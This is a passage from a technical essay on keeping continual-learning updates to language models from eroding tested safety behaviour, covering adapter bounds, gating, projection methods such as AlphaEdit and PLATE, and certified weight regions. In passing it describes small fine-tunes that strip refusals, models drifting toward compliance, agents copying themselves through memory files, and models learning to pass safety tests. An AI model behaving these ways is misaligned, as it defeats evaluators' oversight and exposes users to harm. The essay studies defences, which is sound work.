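Counting the possible add-ons gives a bound on a different quantity, which is how much better a model can do on its training problems than on new ones. The 13 trained numbers that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at mathematics take up 16 bits each, so they allow at most 2²⁰⁸ adapted models, or about 4 × 10⁶². That is few enough to make the bound useful.

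For one model chosen in advance, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the role of luck. The probability that the model's accuracy on m random problems exceeds its long-run accuracy by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). With N candidate models, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most N times as large. Setting that to 5% and solving for t gives

t = √[(ln N + ln 20) / 2m].

GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, according to *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With N = 2²⁰⁸, ln N is 144.2 and ln 20 is 3.0, so

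t = √(147.2 / 14,946) ≈ 0.099.

With 95% confidence, no setting of the 13 numbers scores more than about 10 percentage points higher on the training problems than it would on fresh problems of the same kind. A model that scores 91% on the training problems would score at least about 81% on fresh ones. This holds for any training method, because the bound covers every setting at once. For an ordinary LoRA with three million 16-bit numbers, the same formula gives a gap of about 4,700 percentage points, so it sets no limit.

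Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed bounds of this type for Qwen3.5-4B. They used the same kind of tiny adapter, rounded each trained number to one of five levels, and applied a penalty that grew with the length of the adapter's compressed description. They also had far more data, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million problems in each of four subjects. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the unadapted model's.

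These bounds assume that the training problems are independent random draws from the same source as the fresh ones. They also assume that the set of candidate models was fixed before anyone drew the problems. The core is part of every candidate, so the second assumption fails if the core has already learned from the training problems, as Qwen models may have.

In practice, a test on fresh problems gives a tighter guarantee. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and N is 1 for a single finished model, so the formula gives a gap of 3.4 points. Like the counting bound, this guarantee applies only to problems of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantees fail when the subject changes, unless labeled data from the new subject is available.

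Neither calculation compares the adapted model with the original. Suppose an add-on is a single bit, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and 1 makes it comply with every harmful request. With two candidate models, the formula gives a gap of 1.6 points on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy at mathematics would almost certainly carry over to new problems, but its answers to harmful requests could have changed completely.

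### Skills and dispositions

Limiting an add-on's capacity restricts what information it can add to the model. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold about as much as a short phrase, so they cannot contain a chapter of a chemistry textbook. If a developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data, an add-on this small cannot put much of it back. The agent could still read the material during a task or save it as text.

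Selecting a behavior that the core can already produce takes much less information. Picking one of a million behaviors requires about 20 bits, and the 13 numbers have 208. That is enough capacity, though not every core will have a setting that selects a given behavior. Similarly, the one-vector prefixes in the sorting experiments could select a skill the model already had but failed to teach it a new one. The ten examples that stopped Llama-2-7B-Chat from refusing harmful requests also did not have to teach it how to answer them.

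A *disposition* is a tendency to use one's abilities in a certain way, such as to refuse, flatter or deceive. Language models learn from text by people with every sort of disposition, so a capable core can probably produce most of them, and limits on learning new skills therefore offer little protection against a bad one. The problem may grow with the size of the core. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get most of the benefit of full fine-tuning, and they expect a handful to be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of weights.

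This happens only if training favors the bad disposition, but nobody has to intend it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less, even when a user's reasons are bad, without acquiring any new skill.

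### Whether earlier safety tests still apply

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that safety evaluation usually relies on the tested model being the one that people use. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, likewise notes that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, static base model.

With a frozen core, the tested file remains in use, but users receive the outputs of the core and the add-on together. The old test results still apply to requests that don't use the add-on, and to all requests once it is removed. When the add-on is active, those results are evidence from a related model. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the outputs have changed, which can't be determined from the unchanged file alone.

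Some test results for the core should carry over better than others when an add-on is attached. If evaluators only asked the core for dangerous information and it refused, an add-on could change its tendency to refuse. If they trained add-ons to bring out dangerous abilities and still found none, the result is more likely to hold for other add-ons of similar size and type. This still isn't proof, because training can fail to find an add-on that would bring out those abilities.

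Evaluators also have to test the version that the developer releases. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares 51 adapted models before and after merging. The researchers decided in advance to trust a merged model only if at least 99% of its answers to 3,406 prompts matched the unmerged model's and its main scores differed by no more than two points. Three of the 51 passed. In the worst case, 92.4% of the answers matched, so about 260 differed, although the core and the adapter were the same.

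Retesting a model after every update is expensive if it learns constantly, and the model might also learn from the tests how to pass them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has proposed separating stable components, which contain the safety behavior, from components that learn. A frozen core with an add-on has this structure, but the separation alone does not preserve the safety behavior.

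### Bounded and legible updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks of continual learning are much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable than when they are bounded and legible. An update is legible if people can read what the model has learned, as they can with a file of notes. An auditor could search the notes for signs of a changed goal, a filter could remove dangerous material from them, and a developer could delete them if the agent had drifted too far. These checks are much harder when the learning is stored in opaque weights, especially if many copies of the model share those weights.

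The main objection is that safer agents may be less capable. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* warns that competitors might overtake agents that learn only through text. Language models handle large amounts of new, interconnected material in their context poorly, so the hardest research tasks may require unbounded changes to the weights. If the riskier agents are much more capable, developers will have a reason to release them.

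Text also has risks. An agent whose learning is all in text files could copy itself by copying the files, without stealing any weights. Even legible memories make audits harder, because evaluators can't easily recreate months of experience before a model's release. The essay still favors text on balance, and its case for legibility is convincing, since each of those checks requires readable memories.

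The bound on updates in the essay limits drift from the tested model. Earlier test results remain valid only if it limits drift in behavior, which a bound on the weights does not ensure. The 13-number adapter can hold only a strictly limited amount of information, but it may change answers on any subject, and an auditor could not tell which ones by reading the 13 numbers. A text memory changes no weights, but a note such as "never refuse a request" could affect every conversation. An auditor could at least find that note by reading the memory.

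The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes *drift bounds*, which would require a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from its tested state. Regulators could measure how far the weights have moved exactly and with little computation, but that distance is a poor predictor of behavior. They could measure changes in behavior directly only on a sample of inputs, which might miss a harmful change. A bound on weights does limit behavior if someone has first worked out which weights are safe. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli) does this for agents that play two simple games.

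## Added constraints that do confine behavior

To keep an update within its scope, a developer needs to constrain inputs or outputs as well as weights. The constraint can determine when the add-on runs, which inputs its matrices respond to, or how much the outputs may change. Each design gives a guarantee for some set of inputs, but the usual difficulty is that this set differs from the one the developer wants to protect.

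### Gates that decide when an edit applies

An operator can choose by hand which requests use an add-on, or a *gate* can decide automatically for each input. In 2022, Eric Mitchell and colleagues built SERAC, which leaves the original model unchanged and stores each correction as text. A trained classifier estimates whether a new input falls within the scope of a stored correction. If it does, a smaller second model answers using that correction; otherwise, the original model answers.

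GRACE, which Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the gate inside one layer. For each edit, it stores the vector that entered the layer (the key), a trained replacement for the layer's output, and a radius. When a new vector falls within the radius of a stored key, the layer outputs that key's replacement. Otherwise, it computes its usual output.

While the gate stays closed, the model runs its original computation, so the KL divergence from the original output is exactly zero. ROME's ungated edits change the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one. But a gate can miss related inputs and capture unrelated ones. Suppose GRACE stores the key (3, 4) with a radius of 1. A paraphrase of the edited question that produces (3, 5.5) is 1.5 away and gets the old answer, while an unrelated question that produces (3.5, 4) is 0.5 away and gets the replacement. A radius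 of 2 would include the paraphrase but also capture more unrelated questions.

A developer can at least measure these mistakes. If the gate stays closed on 3,000 random requests from outside the scope, the developer can be 95% confident that it opens on fewer than 0.1% of such requests. The model's average score on these requests, on any metric from 0 to 1, then changes by less than 0.001. However, the answers to the affected requests may change completely, and a user who looks for inputs that open the gate may find them much more often.

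### Separate edits for separate tasks

Hossen and colleagues' CRAFT method edits the residual stream differently for different tasks. Each edit replaces a few coordinates of the vectors at the beginning and end of the prompt. When a new task arrives, CRAFT trains on it briefly and compares the resulting outputs with those of the existing edits. It then adds the task to the group with the most similar outputs, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Tasks in a group share most of their edit, but each also has a small part of its own in the deepest layers.

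In CRAFT, training on a new task changes only the edit shared by that task's group and the task's own private part. Tasks in other groups therefore keep the same outputs, as long as the program still loads the same edit for them. Within the group, CRAFT limits the damage by adding only a fraction h/(h + k) of the new change to the shared edit, where k is the divergence that training caused and h is a setting. With h = 0.1 and k = 0.3, CRAFT adds a quarter of the change.

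At test time, simple classifiers use the model's internal vectors for several prompts to identify the most probable task. CRAFT refits these classifiers after every new task, so an old task can start to receive the wrong edit even though its own edit has not changed. Hossen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to tasks whose predicted identity stays the same. The classifiers also select only from learned tasks, so a prompt that belongs to none of them would still get one of the edits.

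CRAFT performed better overall and forgot less than strong LoRA-based methods on an 8-task sequence and a 15-task sequence, with three base models.

### Memory slots that few old inputs use

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) use a much finer division than one edit per task. They pretrained a model with 1.3 billion weights, replacing one feed-forward block with a *memory layer* of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, each of four heads finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and mixes their values.

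To learn something new, the method trains only the values of slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. It scores each slot by

(share of this batch's lookups) × ln[(N + 1)/(n + 1)],

where N is the number of background batches of ordinary text and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose N is 1,000. A slot that gets 20% of the lookups but appears in every background batch scores 0.2 × ln(1) = 0. A slot with only 5% of the lookups that appears in nine background batches scores 0.05 × ln(100.1), or about 0.23. The first slot probably does general work, such as handling grammar, so the method leaves it alone.

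Because the keys and all earlier layers stay frozen, training cannot change which slots a text looks up. A text that uses none of the changed slots therefore gets exactly its old output. But an old text may use some of them, and the selection of slots to train varies between batches, so with 500 slots per batch, a thousand batches could change up to half of the million slots.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. For the same amount of new learning, its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The 11% drop must come from changed slots that the old questions also use, since nothing else in the model changed.

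Forgetting depends on which slots are trained as well as how many. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a batch used, the model still forgot a lot. Choosing the most-used slots without regard to the background text also caused more forgetting, especially when only 50 slots were trainable. The optimizer had some effect too. The reported figures use the best optimizer for each method, but sparse memory fine-tuning also forgot less when all the methods used the same one.

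Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and again finds little forgetting on two sets of factual questions. In that setting, full fine-tuning learned less and severely damaged performance on GSM8K mathematics problems.

### Updates that give zero on protected inputs

Projection methods let the update run on every input but choose it so that it adds nothing to certain ones. If a layer computes Wk and the update ΔW satisfies ΔW·k = 0, then

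(W + ΔW)k = Wk + ΔW·k = Wk,

so the layer's output for k is unchanged, however large the update is.

Suppose a developer wants to change a layer with two inputs and one output so that the output rises by 4 for the input (1, 0) and stays the same for the input (1, 1). The smallest weight update that produces the increase is (4, 0), but it also adds 4 to the output for (1, 1). Subtracting the update's component along (1, 1), which is (2, 2), leaves (2, −2). This no longer affects the output for (1, 1), but it raises the output for (1, 0) by only 2. Doubling it to (4, −4) gives the full increase for (1, 0) and still adds 4 − 4 = 0 for (1, 1).

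| Input to the layer | Change from (4, 0) | Change from (4, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), to be changed | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1), protected | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 1), not protected | 0 | −4 |
| (1.1, 1), the protected input after an earlier layer has shifted it | 4.4 | 0.4 |

The projected update changes the output for (0, 1), which the ordinary update would have left unchanged. Projection preserves the outputs for protected inputs but can change those for other inputs more than the ordinary update would. If the developer also protected (0, 1), only a zero update would be possible, because the two protected inputs would span the whole space. Changing the output for an input that resembles a protected one is possible, but it requires a large update that can greatly change other outputs. For example, raising the output for (1, 0.9) by 4 would require an update of (40, −40), which would change the output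 for (0, 1) by −40.

The last row of the table concerns networks with more than one updated layer. Cosentino proves that the network's final output for an input stays the same if each layer's update gives zero on the vector that layer originally received for that input. The first layer then produces its old output, so the second layer receives its old input, and so on through the network. If any layer is only approximately protected, later layers receive shifted vectors that their projections were not designed for. In a transformer, each layer receives a separate vector for each token, so protecting a text exactly requires protecting the vectors for all its tokens.

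### AlphaEdit and its protected facts

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies projection to factual edits like those ROME makes. It uses 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to estimate what to protect. The keys for these facts form the columns of a matrix K₀. The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ are a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the protected keys use that direction. AlphaEdit keeps only the directions with very small eigenvalues and restricts every update to the space they span. Within this space, it looks for a small update that produces the new answers and disturbs earlier edits as little as possible.

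Directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero are rare in practice, so Fang and colleagues keep those with eigenvalues up to 0.01. The proof that protected facts stay unchanged assumes eigenvalues of exactly zero, so with this cutoff an update can still change protected outputs slightly, and a larger update can change them more. Earlier edits get weaker protection because the method only penalizes changes to them.

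After 2,000 edits from the CounterFact dataset, LLaMA3-8B preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. The neighborhood score, which measures performance on related facts that should not change, was 89.5% before editing, 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT. Projection helped, but the score still fell by more than 20 points. The related facts need not be among the sampled ones, so the proof would not cover them even with a cutoff of zero.

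Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same results as Fang and colleagues on the original models, including a neighborhood score of 69.0% for LLaMA3-8B. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000, the most Fang and colleagues had tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Extensive editing also damaged the model's general language skills and its handling of requests it should refuse. AlphaEdit computes its protected directions once, from one sample, while edits keep accumulating in the limited space that remains.

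The method also depends on finding the right key. If the software picks the wrong token or layer for a fact, it protects the wrong directions. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's advantage did not carry over uniformly to newer model families, which they attribute to design differences that the software was not built to handle.

### PLATE and protection without old data

For most pretrained models, a developer has no access to the training data and so cannot compute what to protect. PLATE, Cosentino's method, guesses it from the frozen weights. Many hidden units in a trained layer respond to nearly the same direction, and Cosentino takes these repeated directions as a sign of what the old data contained. PLATE then updates each layer by

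ΔW = BAQᵀ.

The fixed matrix Q passes on only the input directions in which the frozen weights are weak, and the fixed matrix B limits changes to output units that largely duplicate others. Training adjusts only A. If an input has no component along Q's directions, the layer's output for it doesn't change. In an ordinary LoRA, the adapter's input directions are learned during training, and nothing keeps them away from the ones that old inputs use.

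Real inputs usually have some component along Q's directions, and Cosentino bounds the forgetting this can cause. Let D be the largest typical change in outputs on the old data that an allowed update of size 1 can cause, to first order. For small updates of size ρ, and under some assumptions about the loss, the worst possible forgetting is between cD²ρ² and CD²ρ² for some constants c and C. Halving D cuts both bounds to a quarter, but some allowed update will cause forgetting unless D is zero.

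In one experiment, Cosentino trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to reasoning problems. PLATE and LoRA both raised the model's mathematics score by about 13 points, but LoRA lowered its instruction-following score by about 16 points, while PLATE barely lowered it. In another experiment, however, LoRA learned more than PLATE when few parameters were trainable.

To test whether the choice of directions explains the result, Cosentino also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Middle English and measured the KL divergence from the original model on modern text. With 3.4 million trained parameters, PLATE reached about 0.24 per token. LoRA's divergence was 3 to 10 times as large, with 4 to 10 times as many parameters. Replacing Q with random directions, at the same parameter count, doubled or tripled PLATE's divergence, while replacing B with a random selection made little difference. This is good evidence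 that an adapter's effect on old inputs depends on which directions it reads. Still, 0.24 per token far exceeds a tolerance of 0.02 for a whole answer.

### Penalties on the outputs

A developer can also directly penalize changes in the model's outputs. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways to teach a model a task without spreading an unwanted disposition. Each method could use a set of examples of good behavior less than a quarter the size of the task data. These examples did not cover every situation where the disposition might appear.

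In the first setting, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers to try to keep its answers on other subjects unchanged. Adding these examples to the training data made the model's behavior on other subjects slightly worse. Giving the examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

Penalizing KL divergence from the original model on the same examples gave one of the two best trade-offs. The other came from *direct preference optimization*, which trains the model to prefer a good answer to a bad one. Soligo and Turner's group had also needed a KL penalty to confine a model's bad advice to medicine. The penalty probably works better than mixing partly because it compares all the model's probabilities with the original's, whereas an ordinary training example only makes one written answer more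 likely.

In the second setting, the researchers trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, users proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation, and no user ever proposed a wrong one. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including on geography and medicine. The researchers used corrections of false claims about capital cities as examples of good behavior.

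*Gradient projection* gave the best result here. It removes the part of each training step that lies along the gradient of the loss on the good examples. If the original step is (3, 1) and that gradient points along (0, 1), the step becomes (3, 0). This keeps the loss on those examples roughly constant for one small step, which is a weaker guarantee than AlphaEdit's because individual outputs can still change. The KL penalty and a similar penalty on internal vectors also did well. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

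Methods that only separate weights did poorly. O-LoRA trains the adapters for different tasks in perpendicular subspaces, but perpendicular adapters can still respond to the same inputs. Azarbal and colleagues left O-LoRA out of their plots because its results were so weak. In Cosentino's Middle English experiment, O-LoRA caused 10 to 100 times as much forgetting as LoRA.

Every method in the comparison sacrificed some performance on the task to improve behavior elsewhere, and none guaranteed that improvement. The added examples also mostly protected behavior similar to what they showed. To stop the model from confirming wrong greatest common divisors, the researchers needed examples about greatest common divisors. In a simpler experiment, they taught a model a rule for coloring points that applied to seven categories of trigger words, then reversed the rule for positive-emotion words. Accuracy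 on all the other categories fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data restored accuracy on that word but usually on little else.

### Checking an update before accepting it

A penalty discourages divergence during training but sets no limit on its final value. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) adds a check after training. The developer keeps a set of old inputs, called *anchors*, out of the training data. A program blends the old and new weights in various proportions and measures the KL divergence on every anchor. It accepts the blend with the largest share of new weights that keeps the divergence on every anchor within the tolerance ε.

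This guarantees behavioral locality on the anchors, because the check uses the maximum and not an average. For other inputs, the guarantee needs two assumptions. If every protected input is within a distance d of some anchor, and the divergence changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the divergence is at most

ε + Ld

on every protected input. With ε = 0.05, L = 2 and d = 0.1, this is 0.25. The number of anchors needed to cover a space can grow exponentially with its dimension, and a rare but dangerous input may be far from all of them.

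Ariq and Shahid tested the rule on a linear classifier that recognizes activities such as walking from phone sensors, as data from new groups of people arrived. Without the rule, final accuracy was 93.0%, and the model lost about one point of accuracy on earlier groups. With ε = 0.05, it lost no accuracy on earlier groups, but final accuracy was only 88.5%. A model that never changed after the first group scored 84.4%, so the rule eliminated slightly more than half of the gain from further learning. They did not estimate L or d, so the experiment supports only the guarantee on the anchors.

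A model can also drift far from its first version over a series of accepted updates, even if each version stays within ε of the one before it. The developer therefore has to compare new versions with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version.

### Regions of weights with a proof

To create a certificate, the developer computes a region of weights before any new training and proves that every model in that region keeps the required behavior. Training can then change the weights in any way that stays inside the region, and nobody has to repeat the check.

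The rule for small updates suggests one such region, which Batra, Karuturi and colleagues define in *The Geometry of Forgetting* as the set of weight changes Δ for which ½ΔᵀFΔ is at most ε, where F is the Fisher matrix for the behavior to protect. This region is an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions where the behavior is more sensitive. But the formula is accurate only for small changes, and a certificate needs a bound that holds everywhere in the region.

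*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method for finding regions with such a bound. CertAlign, by Anisimov and colleagues, constrains training to a certified set of weights, within which every policy provably keeps its behavior on the original task. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. CertAlign uses a smooth stand-in for the desired behavior and moves the weights back into the certified set whenever training leaves it. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) presents a closely related method for keeping an agent's actions safe, which shows how the proof works.

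The developer first lists every situation in which some action is unsafe, together with the safe actions. In the game Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, so moving into a hole from a neighboring square is unsafe. The network gives each action a probability, and the agent takes the most probable one. If a situation has M safe actions, the agent is certain to take one of them when their total probability exceeds M/(M + 1). With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. If their total is 0.68, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.34, while no unsafe action can have more than 0.32. The total changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient methods can optimize it.

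Next, the method computes how low the total could fall if every weight varied within its own interval. Suppose a safe action's logit is a single weight equal to 2, and an unsafe action's logit is a single weight equal to 1. If both weights can move by up to *a*, the safe logit is at least 2 − *a* and the unsafe one is at most 1 + *a*, so the safe logit stays higher whenever *a* is below 0.5. In a larger network, the method passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. An optimizer then widens the intervals as far as it can while keeping the lowest possible total above the threshold.

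During training on a new task, the program clips each weight to its interval after every step. For example, if a weight of 2 may change by at most 0.3 and a training step raises it to 2.5, the program sets it to 2.3. The proof covers every combination of weights inside the intervals, so it holds for any training data and any training algorithm.

The researchers trained agents on one Frozen Lake map with 16 squares, then on a second map with the holes in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with EWC, a standard method that penalizes changes to weights that matter for the old task. They averaged the results over ten runs.

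| Training on the second map | Safe choices in risky situations, first map | Episodes without a fall, first map | First map solved | Second map solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

SafeAdapt solved the first map in only 90% of episodes because its proof covers only avoiding holes, not reaching the goal. Safety and performance differed more in a second game, where agents collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. SafeAdapt's agents never picked a poisoned apple on the old map, but their average reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training. On larger Frozen Lake maps, safety on the old map remained perfect, while performance on the new map fell modestly when the maps reached 8 × 8 squares.

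CertAlign's guarantee is broader because it concerns the old behavior itself. Anisimov and colleagues ran tests on Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft. They found that CertAlign was the only adaptation method that preserved the old behavior both provably and in practice. The agents could still adapt usefully to the new task.

### From small games to language models

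This work has come closest to language models in a test by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. They took text vectors from several commercial language models, trained a single linear layer on them to recognize hate speech, and computed a certified region for that layer. They then updated the layer on five other datasets. The updated classifiers sometimes did slightly worse on the new data, but the certificates guaranteed a substantial part of the accuracy on the original data. The language models stayed frozen throughout. The guarantee covered average accuracy, so individual answers could change.

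Certifying changes inside a language model is much harder because intervals become too wide as they pass through many layers. Suppose a hidden unit's value h is between 1 and 3, and two logits both equal 2h. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the logits as independent numbers between 2 and 6, so it gives a range of −4 to 4 for the difference. Such errors multiply with depth, as they do in the uncertified worst-case bounds. The optimizer has to freeze the early layers almost completely to keep the final intervals narrow, which may leave the model unable to learn.

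This drawback appears even in small networks. In a digit-recognition test with two tasks, the ordinary certified region allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used some data from the second task to decide which weights needed room to move, accuracy rose to 73%. A developer often has no such data when computing the region.

Language models also have too many possible inputs to check individually. SafeAdapt can check all 16 squares of a map, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A certificate based on a sample of texts can guarantee average behavior over similar texts, as in the hate-speech test, but it cannot rule out a bad answer to a particular prompt. Someone also has to define which outputs are unsafe. This is easy for a step into a hole, but whether a paragraph is harmful depends on its meaning and on who asked for it.

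Finally, SafeAdapt's proof assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, but language models usually sample tokens according to their probabilities. If two safe actions have a combined probability just above 2/3, sampling could still produce an unsafe action almost a third of the time. A useful certificate for sampled text would have to guarantee a very low probability of unsafe output at every step, because the risk accumulates over hundreds of tokens.
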